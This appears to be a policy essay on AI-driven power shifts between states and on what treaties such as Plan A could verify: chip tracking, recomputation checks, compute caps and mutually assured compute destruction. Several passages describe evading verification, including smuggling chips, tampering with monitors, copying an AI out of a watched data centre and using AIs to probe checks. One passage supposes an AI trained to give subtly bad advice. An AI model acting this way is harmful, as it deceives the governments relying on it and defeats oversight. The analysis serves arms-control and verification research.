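There is good evidence that advice works. In an experiment that began in 2008, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about the methods or hadn't believed they would be profitable. When researchers returned years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the others. An AI adviser wouldn't leave after a few months as the consultants did, so its effects might last longer.

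Ignorance is only one cause of bad practice, though. A minister can lend cheaply to his cousin's firm knowing that it wastes money. Kang's account of Japan gives an example that doesn't depend on corruption. Japan has excellent economists, and successive governments knew which reforms they recommended, but the economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Kang calculates that at 3 percent it would have ended up nearly twice as large. That probably exaggerates the loss from missed reforms, because Japan's working-age population was shrinking, but politics surely caused some of it.

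In a related point about Plan A, Friedman argues that a state's capacity varies by task. China is good at building infrastructure and directing firms but much less suited to independent auditing, while the United States has strong courts and private expertise but can't easily direct its companies. Outside experts and AI advisers can reduce how much a government agency needs to know, but they can't give it legal authority or make the public accept its decisions.

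Law will also slow some states down. Suppose North lets AIs approve a new factory at once, while South's courts insist that a human judge hear the neighbours' objections. In the earlier comparison of automated economies, a state that took two years to build a factory had about 60 percent of the output of a rival that took six months, after five years. South might still think the hearings worthwhile, since a pause exists to let people argue about what they want.

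A government that can't train the best AI itself would have to get it from abroad, and its rival could have trained that AI to give slightly bad advice on important matters. The government could check every recommendation, but then it would act more slowly than its rival. Or it could use a weaker AI of its own.

Rulers also differ in how much power they are willing to delegate to others. Those who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones and discourage initiative, which is one reason many armies never master Biddle's modern system. They might fear an AI general even more. But if a state delegates everything, its AIs may make mistakes that a slower government would have caught. Until researchers can show that AIs are reliable, using them skillfully includes some reluctance to delegate.

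Early in a pause, AI advisers would therefore probably close most gaps that come from ignorance. Gaps that come from corruption, law, distrust or fear of losing control could last as long as the governments that cause them.

### How far skill can shift power

A lead in skill has a limit, because nobody can do better than best practice. Suppose North and South end up with equal resources and technology, but North reaches best practice and South reaches only 80 percent of it. South then produces 80 units for every 100 North produces, so North has about 56 percent of their combined output.

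Before resources run out, greater skill also speeds up growth. Under the earlier assumptions about an automated economy, North would grow by 15 percent a year and South by 11. If they started with the same machines, after 25 years North would produce about 3.4 times as much as South, or 77 percent of the total. The shares would return to 56 and 44 percent only if South could still obtain an equal share of the resources.

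The same limit may not apply to military skill. The Gulf War coalition lost a few hundred soldiers while Iraq lost many thousands, a much wider margin than any plausible difference in how well the two sides ran their factories. A state that was 20 percent worse at everything might lose the war, rather than just 20 percent more soldiers.

### Turning output into force

Governments differ even more in the share of output they spend on force, which is *m* in the formula. The table shows North's share of combined power for different levels of South's skill and different values of North's *m*. Both states have equal resources, and North's skill is at best practice.

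| South's skill | Same share spent on force | North spends twice South's share | North spends ten times South's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 69% | 92% |
| 80% | 56% | 71% | 93% |
| 67% | 60% | 75% | 94% |

The last row is roughly where Klenow's estimate would put Chinese manufacturing in 1998, counting only misallocation and taking the United States as best practice. Even a skill gap that large moves North's share by ten points from an equal split. Doubling the share of output spent on force moves it by 15 to 16 points at any of these skill levels.

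A doubling of military spending can also look innocent. NATO's members agreed in 2025 to raise their target for core defence spending from 2 percent of output to 3.5 percent over ten years. States go much further in a crisis, as the United States did when its military spending rose from under 2 percent of output in 1940 to more than a third in 1944.

Poor countries can't do this, because their people need most of what they produce. Ding's reply to his critics cites research that corrects for this when it measures national power. Suppose North and South each produce $2 trillion a year, but North has 100 million people, South has a billion, and each person needs $1,000 a year to survive. North has $1.9 trillion to spare and South only $1 trillion. If both economies grew tenfold and their populations stayed the same, North would have $19.9 trillion to spare and South $19 trillion. With that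 much growth after AGI, hardly any state would be too poor to arm, and *m* would depend almost entirely on what its government chose and its citizens would accept.

### What a treaty could limit

Skill is very hard to limit by treaty because inspectors have nothing to count. The Allies tried in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which cut the German army to 100,000 men and abolished its General Staff, the officers who planned its wars. It also made soldiers serve for twelve years so that Germany couldn't train a new reserve every year or two. The Germans kept a general staff under another name and used the long service to train ordinary soldiers for higher ranks. When Hitler expanded the army in the 1930s, it already had many of the leaders it needed.

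States could limit practice instead. Since 1992 members of Europe's main security organisation have had to announce exercises involving 9,000 troops or more and invite observers to those involving at least 13,000. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, and several Western governments believed the real number was much higher. A limit on exercises would be weaker still after AGI, because digital commanders could practise in simulations that nobody outside the data centre would see.

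Another approach would be to allow the less skilled state more robots. If South produced 80 percent as much with each robot as North did, letting it have 25 percent more robots would balance their output. But this would reward bad management and give South an incentive to make its factories look worse than they were. North would also have good reason to suspect that South could improve quickly if the agreement collapsed.

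Limits on force itself look more promising, but a limit on military budgets would need states to report their spending honestly. For years the Soviet government published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles, and in 1989 Gorbachev admitted that the true figure was 77 billion. Inspectors can count missiles and warships more reliably than they can check budgets, though a factory that makes delivery drones could make armed ones next month.

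Sharing methods would probably work better than limiting skill. States could publish how their best factories run, let each other's engineers visit, and open their AI advisers to inspection so that rivals could trust them. In the most relevant precedent, which Ding describes in a separate study, the United States shared complex methods for keeping nuclear warheads safe with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld them from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding concludes that whether states share depends on the nature of the technology and how states pass it on, as well as on their motives. Sharing complicated methods usually requires experts to work side by side, and each state may worry about what else the other's experts will learn.

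States would surely refuse to share military tactics in this way, and a leader might refuse to share anything that made its rival richer. But in the example with 80 percent skill, once growth has stopped, North would lose less than six points of its share of power by teaching South everything it knew about production, compared with 17 points if South secretly doubled its spending on force. North might therefore agree to teach South in exchange for inspections that made a secret buildup much less likely.

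## What an agreement can regulate and what escapes it

North would only trade its methods for inspections if the inspections could find something. Five tests show how far a restraint agreement could control each source of uneven growth:

- whether other states can see the gain
- whether inspectors can count it in a unit both sides accept
- whether they can tell which state it belongs to
- whether it builds up more slowly than other states can respond
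- whether the state that made the gain could undo it

The fourth test compares two speeds. In the earlier example where war destroyed a tenth of the value, a sudden rise of about eleven points in one side's chance of winning was enough to cause a war. A rise of that size is less dangerous when spread over years, but it is still a rough guide to when rivals should worry. Suppose North and South start with equal power, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total power. If North's power grows one percentage point a year faster than South's, North's chance of winning takes about 45 years to rise eleven points. If North's power doubles every year while South's grows by 80 percent, the rise takes just over four years. If the two have equal machines, but North's digital population doubles twice a year and South's once, it takes about one year.

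Responses to suspected violations can be slow too. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile in violation of a 1987 treaty. It left the treaty in 2019, after its complaints had changed nothing.

### Applying the tests

| Source | Can rivals see it? | Can they count it? | Can they attribute it? | Is it slower than a response? | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
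| Permitted growth | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only if growth is slow | Yes, at great cost |
| Digital minds | The hardware, but not the minds | Compute yes, minds no | Partly | No | Yes, though perhaps not ethically |
| Resource capture | Yes on Earth, less so in space | Yes | Yes | Only at an early stage in space | Land yes, ore no |
| Allowed research | Only if states publish it | No | Partly | No | No |
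| Skill | Through its results | Roughly | Yes | Usually | No |

Some of these failures result only from inadequate verification, and others would remain even if verification were perfect. A failure belongs to the first group if an inspector who could enter any building and read any file could correct it.

Permitted growth does well on the first three tests. Satellites can photograph power plants and factories, and inspectors can count robots, apart from disputes over what counts as a robot. Location is a poor guide to ownership, since Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia, but company records usually show who controls a site. Responding in time is harder. Five years of complaints would be harmless if growth rates differed by one point, but too long in a boom like Plan A's. A state could scrap its extra robots, but its citizens would lose the income from them. Even perfect inspection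 couldn't make a government scrap them, so the agreement's limit here is mostly that it needs the government's consent.

Digital minds are harder to regulate because the same chips can do many things. A perfect inspector could find out what every mind in a data centre was doing today, but not what its owner would tell it to do tomorrow. Future use escapes regulation in principle, because owners can change a mind's task within hours, faster than a treaty can be changed. Counting minds also fails in principle, because there is no agreed unit. Minds can only partly be attributed to a state, because a company in South can rent minds that run in North. Undoing the growth is technically the easiest of the five, since owners can store minds they stop running, but it might wrong the minds.

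Resource capture is the easiest of the five to regulate. Inspectors can measure square kilometres of panels or tonnes of ore, and the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its companies' missions. Collectors far from Earth and self-replicating mines are harder to regulate, though better telescopes and inspectors at launch sites would help with both. Only the ore cannot be recovered, even in principle.

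Research meets almost none of the conditions that would let an agreement regulate it. Even an inspector who read every laboratory notebook couldn't tell how much the research was worth, because one page can matter more than ten thousand others. When teams are international or ideas are stolen, it is unclear which state has gained. States also can't give back knowledge. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990 and destroyed most of the technical documents, but its engineers still knew how to build them. The only remedy is to give every other state the same knowledge.

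A treaty can't order a state to be less competent, so in principle it can't regulate how skillfully a state uses its machines, but best practice limits how large the resulting gap can get. Skill is specific to each state almost by definition. It usually changes by a few percent a year, though good AI advisers might close a gap faster. Rivals can estimate a state's skill from its output per machine, although a state can deliberately underperform.

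The share of output that a state spends on military force isn't one of the five sources, but any agreement should still cover it. Inspectors can count missiles, and a state can destroy them, but in an automated economy a government could multiply its missile production within months.

### Finding the chips

Nearly all the work on verifying AI agreements concerns compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives some of the reasons. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train the best models (the amount used has doubled about every six months for a decade), and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

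Plan A's designers estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips sit in data centres so large that they need whole power plants, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the records of chip makers and their customers. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. All of these are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two.

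The customer records are the weak part of this. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites reports by six news outlets totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. A margin of 1.5 percent would be 105,000 chips, and smuggling in 2024 alone may have exceeded that.

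This doesn't refute the estimate, because smuggling flourished while governments spent little on stopping it, and 100,000 chips from 2024 would be about a tenth of a percent of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Cunningham expects in 2030. But if smugglers kept diverting the same fraction of a growing supply, inspectors would miss more than the planners assume. The missing chips would mostly be in China, so American inspectors would depend on China to declare them.

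Public information is a poor substitute for inspection. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, and about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't match what satellites showed. Inspectors with legal access should do much better, but nobody has tried such inspections across a whole country.

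Electricity use provides another check. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would need roughly 2 gigawatts with servers and cooling, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips would need less. A state would struggle to hide that in one place, but a thousand 2-megawatt sites would each look like a small factory. Scattered chips are bad at training one large model together, but they can run separate digital minds well. At the median estimate for GPT-5, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run about 22 million digital workers.

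States could also check where chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two methods. Physical inspections could begin immediately but need access to each data centre. A mechanism on the chip could instead prove its location remotely. One version times how long the chip takes to respond to a coded message from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes under ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip hasn't moved to another continent, as long as nobody has extracted its secret key.

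### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check whether the declared work matches the real work and whether anyone is also doing undeclared work. One way to check the declared work is recomputation. The data centre keeps a sealed record of every job, and inspectors pick a random sample, run those jobs again on a machine both sides trust and compare the results. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To look for undeclared work, inspectors can compare the recorded work with the electricity the chips used and the data that passed through the network.

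*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. According to the report, states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed special-purpose hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years.

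That effort has barely started. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot of recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also mentions a startup, Lucid Computing, that lets a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish whatever it finds, including failures. These are sensible first steps, but under Plan A inspectors would have to check billions of chips' worth of compute, and the states they inspect could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the checks. Forethought's essay on Plan A suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to look for such weaknesses, but concedes that the rule is awkward because people who strengthen the checks need to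 look for them too.

Better verification reduces privacy even when it works. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost all AI activity, at a time when people ask AIs for advice on business, engineering and politics. The plan limits services that never store users' questions to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing 100 billion without that protection. The project replied that its plan would still work if a much larger share of compute went to services that don't store questions. If so, governments could allow more privacy by accepting a little more uncertainty about each other.

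### What states have agreed so far

As of 21 November 2026, no public agreement between the United States and China limits growth, compute or research. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. Before the talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to cover how each side tests advanced models, and said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

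Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less reliable source, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither commitment would slow either country's growth in power.

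During the same visit Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The main limits on compute are export controls, which one state imposes on another. BigGo Finance says the United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the summit, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the controls among the disputes that remained.

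A dialogue could still help prepare for a stronger agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use such a dialogue to develop verification measures with China, so that they exist if the two governments ever want them.

### Capping one source moves effort to the others

Suppose North and South sign a treaty that freezes technology and gives them equal territory, equal machines, and equal numbers of digital minds of the same size and speed, but does not limit skill or military spending. As in the earlier example, South produces 80 percent as much as North from the same resources, so North has 56 percent of their combined power if both spend 3 percent of output on their militaries.

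The treaty also changes how each state uses its output. Before, both reinvested 40 percent of it in new machines. Now they can only replace the machines that wear out. In the automated economy used earlier, a machine at best practice produces half a machine a year and a twentieth of all machines wear out each year, so replacement takes 10 percent of North's output. North can put the 30 percent it no longer reinvests to other uses.

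If North spends half of its freed output on weapons, its military spending rises from 3 to 18 percent of output. If South meanwhile spends all of its freed output on its citizens, North's share of power rises from 56 to 88 percent. South can respond by also spending half of its freed output on weapons, which brings North's share back down to about 57 percent, but both states then spend about a sixth of their output on their militaries. The cap on machines has shifted their competition from growth to arms, though neither state has broken the treaty.

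Something similar happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the largest navies and gave Britain, the United States and Japan tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a navy could build, and the navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. In 1930 they agreed to limit their cruiser fleets as well, and four years later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty system. Japan had also designed some support ships so that its shipyards could quickly turn them into aircraft carriers, a form of latent power in the sense used here.

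Caps still do some good, because a state can't always make up for a cap on one source of power by working harder on another. If North had more machines before the treaty, equal caps on machines would remove that advantage, and once North reached best practice, more effort on skill could not restore it. So a treaty that can't cap everything should leave out sources that soon reach a natural limit, such as skill, and cap those that don't. Here that means adding a limit on weapons before trying to regulate how well South runs its factories.

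The same reasoning supports capping several sources at once. If a treaty capped robots first and weapons later, states would build weapons in the interval, and the second negotiations would start from a worse balance than the first.

### What three designs leave open

A near-total halt to AI development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is a third design alongside Plan A and Davidson's software-first slowdown (which freezes the supply of chips). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty of this kind, with a full draft text, stages for getting from today's world to the agreement, and methods for finding existing chips. Under the treaty, states would block superintelligence until they could develop it safely.

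| Source | Plan A | Near-total halt | Software-first slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted growth | Caps robots and compute, leaves other machines free | Free, but slower without AGI | Bans new chips, leaves robots free |
| Digital minds | Limited by the cap on compute | Few, on a stock of chips that may shrink | Grow as software improves |
| Resource capture | Partly covered, since AI-run industry stays in monitored zones | Free | Free |
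| Allowed research | Public, with some techniques banned from use | AI research mostly stops | AI software continues at a slower pace |
| Skill | Free | Free | Free |

A near-total halt would slow the growth gap most, because it would start before AGI and people would still do most of the work. But a halt also makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose a state hides 1.5 percent of the chips that exist in 2030. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows ten-thousandfold by 2040, so the hidden chips become a negligible fraction of the total. If the chip stock stays frozen, the hidden chips remain about 1.5 percent of it. If a halt also destroys existing chips and chip factories, the hidden chips could become the most powerful cluster in the world.

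The AI Futures Project considers Plan S a serious option that might be better than its own plan. A reader of the project's announcement argued that a halt would give people time to become more intelligent, for example through genetic technology. The project doubted that most people would adopt this in less than two generations, and worried that more intelligent people might race faster to superintelligence. The timing of adoption would also affect relative power between states. If a halt limited only AI, one state could adopt human enhancement decades before another, and the effects would last for generations.

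A software-first slowdown leaves robots unrestricted, at least in Davidson's version. The critic who objected to Plan A's surveillance notes that China already leads the United States in industrial robots, batteries, power plants and machine tools. A freeze on chips would therefore preserve an American lead in digital minds while China extended its lead in machines. The two leads might roughly offset each other for a while, or one might matter much more. Another participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks that restricting compute while software continued could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but there is no published calculation behind this guess. If one country's industrial economy doubled every year over that period while another's grew by 80 percent a year, the ratio of the first to the second would increase by a factor of 5 to 24.

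None of the three designs caps skill, and none obviously limits how much of a state's output goes to weapons. Both could probably stay uncapped in a short pause with slow growth, but would be much harder to ignore in Plan A's economy, where the spare output is vast.

### Destroying the gains if the deal fails

Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction passes the fifth test by force, because if one state broke the deal, its rival could undo most of that state's growth since the deal began.

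To reverse a cheating state's gains, a rival would have to destroy its robots and chip factories as well as its data centres. Forethought's essay argues that the state could quickly rebuild its data centres if its chip factories survived, and its chip factories if its robots survived. By the late 2030s, robots, chip factories and data centres would together make up most of the physical economy. Even that destruction would set the state back only temporarily. If a tenth of an automated economy survived and doubled every year, it would regain its former size in a little over three years.

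A government that cheats could also prepare for its rival's attack. Davidson imagines one that tampers with the monitoring equipment, starts a secret project and keeps copying its best AI out of the data centre as the AI improves. When its rival attacks, the government keeps its lead even though it loses the data centre. The government might also send troops to defend the site, so Davidson suggests barring each country's forces from the area near its own data centres abroad.

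His main doubt, however, is whether a government would carry out a threat that would cost it most of its own economy. Companies would lobby hard against it. As Davidson notes, Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and far more money would be at stake here.

A toy calculation shows when South should carry out a threat to destroy North's compute. Suppose North cheats, and South values its present position at 100. If South destroys all the compute it can reach and North does the same in return, South ends up with 40. Racing instead would leave South with nothing if it is ruined and an expected 70 otherwise. South should therefore attack only if it thinks racing carries more than a 43 percent chance of ruin. Many governments would estimate a lower chance, and one that estimated a higher chance today might be replaced by one that didn't.

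The threat could still work without being certain. If cheating would gain North 30 and destruction would cost it 60, North should hold back unless it thinks the chance of destruction is below one in three. So even a South that probably wouldn't act might deter North, a possibility Davidson's argument underweights. But a bold leader could gamble that South won't act.

States could also use the weapon for the wrong reasons. The critic of the AI Futures Project imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and triggering destruction to gain a relative advantage. A frightened or unstable leader might trigger it by mistake. In a nuclear crisis, radar can show that missiles are coming, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a judgement that experts dispute. Friedman adds that nuclear missiles deter partly because many would survive an attack,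 whereas a rival has an incentive to seize or destroy exposed data centres first.

The project replies to the critic that even a loose arrangement is better than today's, and that it would welcome better procedures. One obvious addition is a step short of destruction. Plan A's chips already need regular messages from the rival country to keep running, so a government could withhold the messages for a week while the two sides argued, then let the chips start again. This threat would be much easier to carry out than destruction, but a state could still use it as blackmail, and it wouldn't stop robots or factories that ran without such chips.

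### Handing hard power to an AI

Uneven growth might not matter if states stopped relying on their own forces. The essay that proposed AI as an enforcer between states argues that competing governments could hand their weapons to AI systems that would keep a fixed agreement indefinitely, provided the AIs can work out such a deal and people trust them. Rival AIs could inspect each other, or jointly train a successor to hold the weapons. Small agreements could grow into larger ones.

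How much an enforcer would help depends on when it arrives. In the earlier case, North's power doubles every year and South's grows by 80 percent, so North's share rises from 50 to 68 percent in seven years. Suppose only the final division of the future matters, states divide it by relative power, and war would destroy a tenth of it. If a trusted enforcer is ready today, South can lock in about half, and it accepts because fighting would give it 45 percent on average. North might prefer to wait for 68 percent, but it knows that South would rather fight now than end up with 32. If the enforcer needs seven years of testing, South must either fight now or wait and rely on North's promise to give it more than 32 percent.

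The handover also makes a temporary lead permanent, since the shares at the time of the deal decide the terms. The essay accepts this. States that expect a handover would have good reason to get ahead first, so the prospect of an enforcer makes growth in the years before it more important.

The enforcer would also have to keep up as states became able to build more weapons. Suppose it starts with ten times as much force as North could build in a year. If North's output grows by 80 percent a year, then after about four years North could build as much force as the enforcer started with in a single year. The enforcer would need either a growing share of the economy or the right to inspect factories and close any that made weapons. Inspections would bring back all the problems of verification, although a trusted AI with a monopoly on force would be much better placed to solve them than an inspector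 who had to ask permission.

### When one power already dominates

According to another argument, AI will probably let one country or coalition dominate everyone else within a few decades, by treaty or by war, and the winner should then pause for a long time. The winner's armies of AIs could stop anyone else from building dangerous weapons, so it wouldn't matter if some countries grew faster than others. In the strongest version, small nuclear powers would receive guarantees of sovereignty and a larger share of resources if they disarmed.

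A state still has to become dominant first. A rival that sees this about to happen faces the most dangerous kind of shift in power, one that is both large and sudden. The argument therefore covers what happens after the riskiest period and explains little about how states would get through it.

A dominant power could also lose its lead. If it held 90 percent of the world's strength, a rival with the other 10 percent that grew one percentage point a year faster would catch up in about 220 years. A rival that doubled its strength every year while the dominant power grew by 80 percent would catch up in about 21 years. The United States was far ahead of every other country in 2000, and its lead is much smaller now. To stay dominant for thousands of years, a power would have to limit other countries' growth, which would require the same caps and inspectors as a treaty. It could impose them without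 consent, which would make enforcement easier but the pause much less fair. If the dominant power were a coalition, its members could also outgrow one another.

Nuclear weapons may prevent this kind of dominance altogether. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a nuclear state with 5 percent of the world's power could still deter one with 90 percent from invading it. Deterrence is a better reason to think that uneven growth matters less, because it would protect weak states during the shift as well as after it. But a state that kept its territory this way could still get very little when the others divided up the sea, the solar system or the galaxies.
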